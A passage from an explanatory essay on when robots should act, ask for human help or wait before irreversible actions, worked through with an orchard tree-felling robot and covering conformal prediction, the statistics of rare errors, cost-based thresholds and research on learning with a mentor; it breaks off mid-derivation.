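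The robot met its targets for plans by often asking for help, at a rate that depended on the instructions. In simulation with a target of 85%, it asked in 18% of cases when the instruction used unusual names for objects, in 69% when it left the direction vague and in 79% when it left the number vague. A simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a set total, needed help in 81% of kitchen tasks to get the same share of plans right. With GPT-3.5, an older and more biased language model, KnowNo still got 87% of kitchen plans right, but asked for help in 86% of tasks. This agrees with the theory, since the method asks more questions when the score is worse.

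The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and a robot that chooses the right bowl can still drop it. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were right but only 76% of the tasks succeeded. Ren and colleagues name this as their main limitation, along with the assumption that the text description matches the scene. They also assume the person always answers correctly. For the orchard robot, the comparable guarantee would cover the decision to fell tree 214 but not the direction in which it falls.

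Tasks with several steps need an extension, because each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not separate draws from one source. KnowNo treats a whole task as one case. It scores the task by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right option, and the robot uses the same cut-off at every step. If the right option clears the cut-off at the weakest step, it clears it at all the others. The robot then either acts correctly or gets a correct answer from the person, so it stays on the kind of path that the calibration tasks followed, and the guarantee applies to the complete task. If ten steps each had a separate 95% guarantee and misses were independent, about 40% of tasks could contain at least one miss.

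### What later systems changed

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever plan it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. The robot generates ten candidate movements, and a learned model of the world predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and compares them with the instruction. The options also include "none of the above". If one movement remains after the conformal step, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and later trains on the correction.

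Yuan and colleagues also require the set to contain every option the person would accept, whereas KnowNo's set needs to include only one. This makes the robot less likely to guess an unstated preference. In one of KnowNo's own examples, the robot was told to put the soda in "the drawer" when there were two. The set contained only the top drawer, which happened to be the one the person meant. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards top drawers.

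Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions and tested on 40, with a target success rate of 85%. When the robot sorted a cup into one of two bins, people had to control it in 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will and 16% when disagreement in an ensemble triggered requests for help. After training on the corrections, the robot succeeded in 85% of the cup trials. Success was slightly below the target in simulation and on a harder block-insertion task.

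A breakdown of the cup trials is less encouraging for irreversible actions. Before the extra training, the robot succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and executed a wrong action in 3. Afterwards, it succeeded in 34 and executed a wrong action in 6. The training replaced appropriate requests for help with actions, most of them right and some wrong. The numbers are small, but if a wrong action is 500 times as bad as a question, the robot is worse after the extra training despite its higher success rate. The method also assumes that the predicted outcomes match what would really happen, which is a strong assumption for a tree that has never been cut before.

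Other work aims to reduce how often robots ask for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller conformal sets, which led to fewer requests than the methods it was compared with. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, lists further variants, including one that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. It describes KnowNo's guarantee as marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases, and as dependent on calibration and test cases that come from the same source.

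### Averages and chosen cases

A guarantee about the average error rate can hold even if the robot is always wrong about one group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Suppose 3% of the trees in the orchard belong to an old variety that the classifier has never handled well. A robot with a 5% miss rate could be wrong about every one of them and still meet its guarantee.

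No method can guarantee the same rate for each individual case without further assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues recount earlier proofs that any such method for predicting a number must produce intervals of infinite average length. For the orchard robot, this would mean asking about nearly every tree. They also show that a weaker guarantee is almost as demanding. To guarantee at most 5% misses in every possible group that makes up a tenth of the population, a method can do essentially no better than aim for 0.5% misses overall. Guarantees are easier for groups that the engineer names in advance. Calibrating separately for each apple variety gives each one its own guarantee, but it requires enough labelled trees of every variety, including the rare ones.

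The error rate can exceed ε among the cases in which the robot chooses to act. If ε is 1% and the robot examines 1,000 trees, it can expect up to ten misses. If it acts alone on only 50 of the trees, all ten misses could be among them, and one in five of those fellings would be wrong. The guarantee therefore limits the error rate among the cases in which the robot acts to ε divided by the share of cases in which it acts.

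Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, report an example of this from an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data, which used conformal sets with a nominal miss rate of 1%. More than 30% of the sets that contained only the label "active" were wrong, and these sets mark the compounds a chemist would pursue. The orchard robot would similarly act on a set that contains only "diseased". Jin and Ren cite KnowNo among the methods that implicitly trust small sets in this way.

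Their remedy is to calibrate only on cases that the same selection rule would have picked, which for the orchard robot are roughly the calibration trees it would have felled. In tests on drug discovery and health risks, this kept the promised rate for the selected cases, whereas ordinary sets missed too often under some selection rules and too rarely under others. However, it leaves less data for calibration. If the robot would have felled 50 of 1,000 calibration trees, only those 50 count, and they cannot support a target miss rate below about 2%.

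The farmer can also lose the guarantee by adjusting the error rate ε after seeing the data. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that the rate must be chosen independently of the data. If the farmer tries 5%, finds the questions annoying and settles on 8% because the resulting sets look convenient, the standard proof no longer applies. The paper gives bounds that hold for all rates at once, which allow such choices.

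In some robot monitors, the guarantee covers false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates an alarm for a two-armed robot on normal runs only. This limits the share of normal runs that set off the alarm, but not the share of failures that the alarm misses. Limiting false alarms is useful for reversible work because it prevents needless stops, but missed failures matter more before an action that cannot be undone, such as sawing into a tree trunk.

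### When calibration and use differ

The ranking argument in the proof requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration trees and the new tree are equally likely to appear in any order. This holds for independent draws from one population, but not if the robot is calibrated in July and works in October, because the leaves would distinguish the new trees from the old ones. The paper on the two-armed robot says that hardware wear, sensor drift, and changes in the surroundings or the operator's behavior also tend to break exchangeability over time.

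The robot's own actions can cause the shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with groups of machines that update their safety margins from calibration data. New margins change how the machines behave, which can change the errors that the margins are supposed to bound. Similarly, after an orchard robot has felled the obviously diseased trees, a larger share of the remaining suspicious trees are healthy. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of training for this reason.

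One repair is to weight the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this for situations in which the mix of cases changes but the link between appearance and truth stays the same. Each calibration case gets a weight w, the frequency of its kind in use divided by its frequency in calibration. The method then replaces the equal shares in the ranking with

p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x))

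where x is the new case and the sum runs over the calibration cases. The new case has a share too, w(x) divided by the same total, which the method places at an infinite score as a precaution.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration trees were young and 20 old, but the robot now works in an orchard where half the trees are old. Each old tree gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each young one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the weights add up to 100. When the robot examines another old tree, that tree's share of the total weight is 2.5/102.5, or 2.4%. For any ε below this, the robot has to keep every option and ask. Weighting also reduces precision. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 64, so the 100 weighted trees provide about as much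 precision as 64 unweighted ones.

Weighting needs a good estimate of the ratio, which engineers can learn from pictures of the new orchard that the farmer hasn't labelled. But it cannot fix the October problem, because the link between yellow leaves and disease no longer holds there. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) stresses that the method assumes such a link is the same in both settings. Weighting also cannot help with a kind of damage that is absent from the calibration data, because there are no examples of it to weight more heavily.

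Another repair adjusts the miss rate during use. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) replaces the fixed ε with a working value that changes after every decision:

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + γ(ε − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working value by 0.95 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05. Six misses in a row take it from 5% to below zero. The robot then keeps every option and asks about the next 15 trees, but if every miss was a felling, it has already cut down six healthy trees.

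*When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses this update for robot safety, notes that the update's long-run guarantee does not require exchangeability. The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. The working value cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, so after T decisions the average miss rate differs from the target by at most (1 − ε + γ)/(γT), provided ε is below one half. With the numbers above, the difference could still be 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 decisions. For a target of one in 500 with the same step size, the limit on the difference takes about 50,000 decisions to fall to the size of the target.

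The update also depends on finding out the truth after every decision. The farmer supplies it when the robot asks, but if the robot fells a tree, somebody has to examine the wood, and any correction comes only after the loss. Robotics experiments have run into milder forms of this problem. *ELLIPSE* (2026) predicted the path of a robot on staircases and compared several ways of setting the uncertainty. An online method came closest to the 90% target but required information that a robot in use wouldn't have.

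ConformalDAgger, from *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), recalibrates a robot's uncertainty using occasional feedback from a person. In one test, a robot learned to wipe a whiteboard with straight strokes, and the person then switched to a zigzag. The robot's uncertainty grew until it asked for help, while two methods without this recalibration failed to detect that help was needed.

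### Counting rare errors

Most of the targets in these experiments were between 75% and 90%, but the orchard robot must make far fewer errors than those targets allow. If one felling in 500 is wrong, felling without asking costs as much on average as asking, so the robot must make mistakes less often than that to be worth trusting alone.

The conformal rule requires a minimum amount of data for any such target. It uses the k-th smallest of n scores, so k cannot be larger than n, which gives n ≥ 1/ε − 1. For a target of one miss in 500, that is 499 cases. KnowNo's 400 scenarios are too few for this target, and the 80 pairs that Yuan and colleagues used could not support a target below one in 81.

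With exactly 499 cases, q is the largest of the scores, so a single tree determines the cut-off. If the laboratory mislabelled one tree that the classifier judged correctly with 99% confidence, q is at least 0.99, and the robot will keep almost every option and ask almost constantly. Even with correct labels, there is a 5% chance that the 499 trees happen to be so easy that q is too low and the true miss rate is above three in 500.

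To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than one in 500, the engineer needs about 1,500 cases. A tester who just counts errors, without using conformal prediction, needs the same number. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

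| Error rate | Smallest calibration set | Error-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | about 300 |
| 1 in 500 | 499 | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | about 3 million |

These numbers are minimums. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 2,400 trials instead of 1,500 to show the same rate. Even a robot that errs only once in 5,000 trials, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a one in four chance of making at least one error in 1,500. General-purpose bounds can require much more data. *CompCPZ* (2026) uses one in which the number of calibration cases is ln(2/β)/(2ρ²), for a precision of ±ρ with confidence 1 − β. A precision of 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 461,000 cases. The rule of three needs only 1,500 because it applies to a narrower question and assumes that no errors occur in the trials.

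A decision counts as a trial only if the robot would have acted on it. If the robot would fell one flagged tree in ten, 1,500 trials require 15,000 flagged trees. The trials must also be independent, so 1,500 photographs of 300 trees don't count as 1,500 trials. Neighbouring trees share soil, light and infections, so a row of ten may provide little more evidence than one or two trees from separate orchards. Testers can run the trials without felling any trees by recording what the robot would have done and having a laboratory test a twig from each tree, as long as the laboratory is more reliable than the robot.

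### One error in a million

A farmer might accept one wrong felling in several hundred, but that rate would be too high if a wrong felling could kill a person. To show an error rate below one in a million, testers need about 3 million independent trials without an error. At one tree a minute, day and night, this takes 5.7 years, and the robot and its software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

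In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about programs such as aircraft controls, where the usual target was about one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than 300 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could establish such a rate in a practical amount of time. They found that models that extrapolate from the falling rate of faults during debugging also needed excessive testing.

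Engineers can also run the trials in simulation, where 3 million trees may take only a few days. They can concentrate on difficult cases, such as dusk, fog and unusual varieties, and weight the results by how common these are. However, the resulting error rate is for simulated trees. If the simulator leaves out a kind of harmless leaf damage that affects one real tree in 1,000, even a perfect record in simulation doesn't show how the robot would handle it. Engineers would need about 3,000 real trees to have a 95% chance of finding at least one with that damage. Simulation is therefore useful for finding errors that engineers can imagine, but it is weak evidence that no others exist.

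Staged deployment uses real work as the test. At first the farmer confirms every felling, and the robot gains more freedom only after a long enough record. This can be cheap, as in the orchard, where 1,500 questions cost as much as three healthy trees. If the robot's true error rate turns out to be one in 5,000, each later felling without a question saves on average 0.9 of the cost of a question, so the farmer recovers the cost of the 1,500 questions after about 1,700 more trees. The method works well for establishing error rates like one in 500, because a long enough record accumulates within a season. For one in a million, the confirmed stage would last as long as the test it was supposed to replace. In either case, a software update or a move to another orchard weakens the record, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

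Using two checks can reduce the number of trials needed if the checks fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 cases and the robot fells a tree only when both agree. With independent failures, both would be wrong once in a million cases, and 3,000 trials per check would be enough to show it. But if the second check is wrong in a tenth of the cases in which the first one is, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. Showing that the second check fails in at most one in 1,000 of the first one's errors takes 3,000 such errors, and collecting those takes 3 million trials, as many as testing the two checks together would. Butler and Finelli raised this objection against running several independently written versions of a program. It applies even more strongly to ensembles of networks that learn from the same images. A camera combined with a chemical test of the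 sap is more promising, because it's hard to think of a cause that would make both fail.

To reach very low failure rates, engineers combine test data with assumptions about the situation. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses conformal sets to bound where a person near a robot could be. It reports fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours in a setting where a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each operating hour. A variant that assumed bell-shaped errors instead of calibrating on data did not reach that level. The result also depends on a safety standard's assumption about how fast people can move. The researchers removed all test data that violated this assumption, so the result does not cover someone who stumbles towards the robot faster than the standard assumes.

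## Setting the required confidence when an action cannot be undone

The orchard robot's target of at most one wrong felling in 500 is calculated from the farmer's costs. The same calculation gives a threshold for any action, as long as someone can say how bad each mistake would be.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a tree is diseased, c the cost of a question and L the loss from felling a healthy tree. Assume for now that the farmer always answers correctly. Felling without asking then loses (1 − p)L on average, and asking loses c whatever the tree's condition. Felling is the better choice if

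(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L

For the orchard robot, the threshold is 1 − 1/500 = 0.998. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a question costs 5 because the farmer has to walk across the field to look at the tree, the threshold falls to 0.99. If a phone app cuts the cost of a question to 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.9998, so a robot should ask more often when questions cost less.

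The robot can also leave the tree alone. If a diseased tree left standing eventually kills one healthy neighbour, leaving it loses 500p on average. This is less than the loss from asking a question only if p is below 0.2%. The robot should therefore ask when p is between 0.2% and 99.8%.

This kind of rule is known as the reject option. The engineer C. K. Chow developed it decades ago for machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. Derner cites Chow's work as a classical source.

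The threshold applies to the true probability, so a robot whose estimates could be one percentage point too high would have to ask even when it reports 100% confidence.

### A gate with an explicit table of losses

Derner's CATWAY extends the same reasoning to instructions that can be wrong in several ways. It sorts them into four conditions: clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if there are three types of bolt in stock. An instruction is infeasible if the robot lacks a tool or ability it needs, and unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without the authority to give it. The robot can execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and the operator sets a loss for each combination. These are the standard values:

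| Robot's action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2 instead of 1 because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. The gate computes the expected loss of each action from the probabilities of the four conditions and takes the action with the lowest. With these values, it executes an instruction only if

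p_clear > 5 p_ambiguous + 2 p_infeasible + 18 p_unsafe

Each number on the right is the loss from executing minus the loss from asking. If the probabilities are 90% clear, 4% ambiguous, 3% infeasible and 3% unsafe, the right side is 0.80 and the robot executes. Moving two percentage points from clear to unsafe raises the right side to 1.16, and the robot asks.

If the instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear is above 18/19, or about 94.7%. For a general loss u from executing an unsafe instruction, the threshold is (u − 2)/(u − 1). This is 75% for a loss of 5, 99.0% for a loss of 100 and 99.8% for the farmer's loss of 500. The condition for refusing does not depend on u, so with a higher loss the robot asks more questions but does not refuse more often.

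To estimate the four probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and then score its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk between 0 and 1. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the votes and scores. Derner fitted it on 432 household instructions and then tested it without further changes on three sets: 441 other household instructions, 181 for a factory arm and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a collection of smart-home navigation tasks by other authors. The tests used three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step, which makes six configurations. The table gives the mean loss per instruction, averaged over the six:

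| Method | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Ten votes with the same loss table | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| Conformal sets built from the votes | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| One threshold on the top probability | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Model chooses after reading the loss table | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model writes a plan with no gate | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
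| Model chooses with no loss table | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

Derner compared CATWAY with the last three methods in each configuration. CATWAY had a significantly lower loss in all 18 household comparisons, 9 of 18 for the new robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV, and never a significantly higher one. However, those three methods had no labelled examples to learn from. Conformal sets and the single threshold used the same labelled data as CATWAY, and neither differed significantly from it outside the household set. The tests therefore do not show that the more elaborate estimate is better than a plain threshold in new settings. Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants by a rule that used only calibration data, but defined the variants and the rule after seeing test results.

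CATWAY had lower losses but was also more cautious. It asked questions about 29% of the household instructions and executed 72% of the clear ones, while the model that chose without a loss table asked questions about 23% and executed 92%.

### When ten votes agree

The votes alone failed in two of the six configurations because the ten answers were almost always unanimous. Ten out of ten does not mean certainty, so the vote formula adds a small constant ν to the count for each condition:

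p = (votes + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

If all ten votes are "clear", the share for that condition is proportional to 10 + ν, and the share for each of the others is proportional to ν. Under the rule above, the gate executes only if 10 + ν > 25ν, so ν must be below 5/12, or about 0.417. Derner fitted ν to the household data and got 0.447 for the Gemma model and 0.562 for Claude Haiku, both without reasoning. In both configurations, the gate therefore asked instead of executing even when all ten votes were "clear", and it never executed a clear instruction in any test.

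On household instructions, this caution did little harm because 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. With the new robots, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, so every question was unnecessary. On TRUST-NAV, the votes-only gate lost 0.49 per instruction in each of these configurations, while CATWAY lost 0.13 and 0.09. CATWAY avoided the failure because its graded scores still vary when the votes are unanimous.

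The farmer's costs would make this problem worse. If executing an unsafe instruction costs 500, ν has to be below 10/504, or about 0.02. The lowest value in any configuration was 0.063, so ten matching answers would not be enough evidence to act, and all six votes-only gates would ask about every unanimous vote.

### What zero unsafe executions can show

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of its six configurations. The gate refused in 849 of 852 decisions and asked in the other three, then refused in those too after a scripted reply told it to go ahead. But if the true rate of unsafe executions were 2%, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.98^142) of seeing none in 142 instructions. Derner gives an upper bound of 2.1% for each configuration, which agrees with the rule of three. The 852 decisions do not tighten this bound much because they are six sets of judgements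 about the same 142 instructions.

The result also does not distinguish CATWAY from simpler gates. The gate that used the votes alone and the one that used conformal sets executed no unsafe instructions either. The model that had read the loss table executed four in its first decisions, which is not significantly different from zero.

### The value of waiting

A threshold based on one error cost leaves out part of what makes irreversible actions different, which is that later information can no longer help. Suppose nobody can diagnose a tree by eye, but a laboratory test will give a conclusive answer in a few days. If the tree is diseased, there is a 2% chance that it kills a healthy neighbour in the meantime, so waiting costs 0.02 × 500 = 10. If the tree is healthy, waiting costs nothing. The robot should fell the tree now only if

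500(1 − p) < 10p, or p > 500/510 ≈ 0.98

Now suppose the robot compares only felling the tree today with never felling it. The loss is 500 for either felling a healthy tree or never felling a diseased one, so the robot fells the tree if it is more than 50% confident that the tree is diseased. At 90% confidence, the average loss is 50 from felling and 450 from never felling, so the robot fells the tree. Waiting would lose only 9. The value of keeping the choice open is 41, the difference between the losses from felling now and waiting.

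Two papers from 1974 introduced this idea into economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its value would become clearer later. They showed that the expected benefit of development must be reduced to account for the options it destroys, even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

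If felling could be undone for 20, the robot could fell first and test later. It would lose 20(1 − p) by felling and 10p by waiting, so the threshold would be 67% instead of 98%. The threshold is higher when felling is permanent only because the test result is useless once the tree is gone. A designer who has already counted the full value of the tree and the option of waiting should not add a penalty for irreversibility, because that would count the same harm twice.

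Waiting has this value only if the information can change the decision. A test that clears only half of the healthy trees would still leave the robot felling the other half, so the average loss from waiting would be 10p + 250(1 − p) and the threshold would fall to about 96%. The threshold also falls as delay becomes more harmful. With a conclusive test, it is 91% if waiting with a diseased tree causes a loss of 50 instead of 10, and 50% if the loss is 500. In that last case, delay is as harmful as a wrong felling, and irreversibility gives no reason to prefer waiting.

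### Losses without a limit

A common objection to this rule is that some losses are unlimited. As L grows, the threshold 1 − c/L approaches 1, and no justified estimate reaches 1. If a falling trunk could kill someone and a death counts as an infinite loss, the rule seems to forbid the robot from felling any tree.

This conclusion assumes that not acting carries no risk of the same loss. Suppose a dead tree leans over a footpath. Felling it now has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone the robot has not seen, and leaving it until the farmer arrives has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. Felling is the better choice however large the loss from a death, because both options risk a death and felling risks it less. An unbounded loss rules out an action only if some alternative has a lower chance of that loss. For example, if the robot can close the path, it should do so and wait.

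The objection is more convincing when only the action carries the extreme risk. Treating a death as an infinite loss then makes every other consideration irrelevant, so the farmer would have to answer any number of questions to remove a one in a billion chance of a death. Few people live by that standard, and a farmer who drives a tractor to save an hour accepts some risk of death. A very large but finite loss avoids this result, but the choice may then depend on whether a probability is one in a million or one in ten million, which testers can rarely establish. For such actions, requiring a person's approval or banning the action may be more sensible than setting a threshold that is so hard to check.

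A threshold for single actions also does not limit the total risk over many actions. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident per felling, a robot that fells 10,000 trees has a 63% chance of causing at least one. Judging by the average loss may be acceptable for trees, since the farmer can spread those losses over many seasons, but not for a loss that should never happen.

### Recognising an irreversible action

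The robot can apply a higher threshold only if it knows which actions are irreversible. Felling a tree is irreversible, but pruning may or may not be. Suppose the loss from an unnecessary cut is 20 if the limb regrows and 500 if rot gets in and kills the tree. If the chance of rot is 10%, the average loss is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 500 = 68 and the threshold is 98.5%. A robot that overlooks rot would use a threshold of 95%, and nobody could detect the mistake from its confidence in its diagnosis.

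Designers can list irreversible actions in advance, as Waghmare and Sufi did for software tools, and put any unlisted action in the worst class. But in an orchard, the same cut can be harmless on one tree and fatal on another. Some researchers therefore want robots to learn the difference through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. According to Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, judging reversibility takes a working knowledge of the environment's physics, and reinforcement learning systems normally lack a good enough model of it.

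Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, did without such a model by using the order of events. They trained a network to put pairs of events from recorded behaviour in chronological order. If a robot arm points left before right about as often as right before left, the network cannot predict which came first, and the movement is probably reversible. A standing tree always comes before its stump, so the network can learn their order, and felling the tree is probably irreversible.

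The order of events can mislead in both directions. If the robot always photographs a tree before recharging, the network may treat recharging as irreversible and ask needless questions. It is worse if no recording includes a cut that led to rot, because the network then cannot learn the danger. *Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies other weaknesses in the order test. The test compares events within a fixed time window, so it can miss a slow return to the earlier state, such as a limb that regrows over two seasons. It also uses a single threshold for every kind of action, which designers have to retune for each environment. *Learning to Undo* replaces the test with a running estimate from experience and an explicit rollback step, which can restore a simulation but not a felled tree.

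Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, used human labels instead. Their system, PAINT, learns to detect states that the robot cannot recover from by itself, such as when it has pushed an object off the table. PAINT gives these states a lower reward than any the task can produce, so the robot learns to avoid them. When the robot seems stuck, the system calls a person, who resets the scene and labels part of the recording.

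The system needs few labels because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, and every state before a reversible one is also reversible. It requests a label for the middle state of a recording, then repeats this on the half that is still undetermined. A recording of 10,000 steps therefore needs about 14 labels. In difficult simulated tasks, PAINT needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

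Xie and colleagues use "irreversible" in a weaker sense, because a person can put a dropped object back on the table. They say the robot will inevitably enter some irreversible states while it explores, since it does not know at first which states are irreversible. That is acceptable for dropped objects, but an orchard robot that learned this way would have to kill trees to learn which cuts are fatal.

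Their theorem also shows how accurate the detector has to be. If its error is at most δ in every state, the value of the learned behaviour falls short of the best possible by at most

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, ε is the extra penalty, and γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a detector error of half a percentage point makes this limit at least as large as the gap between the best and worst possible totals, so the limit provides no useful guarantee. The error must also be small in every state, including rare ones, which a low average error does not ensure.

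There is little evidence on how well current robots foresee the effects of their actions. Chen and colleagues examined 64 benchmarks for computer agents and robots and found that only 5 explicitly test whether a system anticipates those effects, and only 3 test whether it can verify the outcome afterwards.

### What asking for help can guarantee

When a robot's mistakes would be irreversible, it can learn from someone who already knows what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this is provably enough. In their model, a robot faces T decisions in a row, and each time it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The paper defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Each action has some probability of avoiding it, and the product of these probabilities is the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe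 across all T decisions.

The robot's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the robot's own chance. The aim is for both the regret and the share of decisions in which the robot asks the mentor for help to approach zero as the number of decisions, T, grows. This approach does not require putting a number on the loss, and it limits the total risk across all decisions, which a threshold for single actions does not.

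Plaut and colleagues assume that the robot can transfer what it learns between similar situations. If the mentor's action is safe for one tree, it must be nearly as safe for a tree that differs only slightly. Formally, for situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K × distance(x, x′)

where m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and K is a constant. They call this local generalization.

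The paper's first theorem shows that this assumption is not enough. In the worst case, any robot that asks about a share of decisions that shrinks toward zero has a regret that approaches 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides all possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the robot choose in another.

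Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions, and K is 1. The robot asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. That makes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then at most about 1 in 77,000, even though no single action is very risky.

The second theorem is positive, but it also assumes that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn from examples. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are also spread out enough that the environment cannot keep presenting the most awkward ones. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations that the policies in the class can label in every possible way. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure, the situations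 don't need to be spread out.

Under these conditions, a fairly simple algorithm brings both the regret and the rate of questions towards zero. It gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer, which keeps the number of mistakes small. It also asks whenever the mentor has not yet recommended the planned action in a similar enough situation. Because of local generalization, this limits the risk of each remaining mistake.

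The orchard robot would therefore ask about any tree that looks unlike those the farmer has approved for felling, even if the classifier reports 99.9% confidence. A cost-based threshold lacks this safeguard.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to robots that also have to do useful work and whose actions change the situations they face next. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untested actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help or prior knowledge, no robot can tell which is which.

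Some earlier guarantees avoid this problem because they measure the robot's performance only in the situations its own actions have led to. A robot that had cut down the whole orchard could count as successful if it then did as well as possible with what was left. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the robot with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows their own path, so the robot's regret keeps growing after an irreparable mistake. They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the sense of the earlier model also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor in the long run.

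The long run may be very long. The number of questions in their theorem grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, the share of decisions in which the robot asks would be:

| Dimensions | In 1 million decisions | In 1 billion decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

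These figures illustrate the trend but do not predict how a real robot would behave. The theorem sets only an upper limit, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples could improve that limit considerably. But a description of a tree, its surroundings and the weather probably needs more than ten dimensions, and no orchard robot will make a billion decisions.

The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The networks that Gaus and colleagues tested lacked this ability to detect unfamiliar cases for most new classes, so harmless herbicide scorch could still be mistaken for the disease.

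The guarantee is relative to the robot's mentor, so a robot that learns from a careless farmer can be as dangerous as that farmer. The 2024 paper argues that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. It suggests that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the application.

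## What human confirmation adds

The cost-based threshold is also less reliable when the farmer is careless, because it was calculated on the assumption that the farmer always answers correctly. The value of confirmation depends on which of the robot's mistakes the farmer would catch.

### A threshold for a fallible person

Let m be the share of mistaken fellings that the farmer wrongly approves. Asking then loses c for the question plus, on average, (1 − p)mL for the mistakes that get through. Felling without asking still loses (1 − p)L, so it is the better choice if

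p > 1 − c/((1 − m)L)

With c = 1 and L = 500, this gives:

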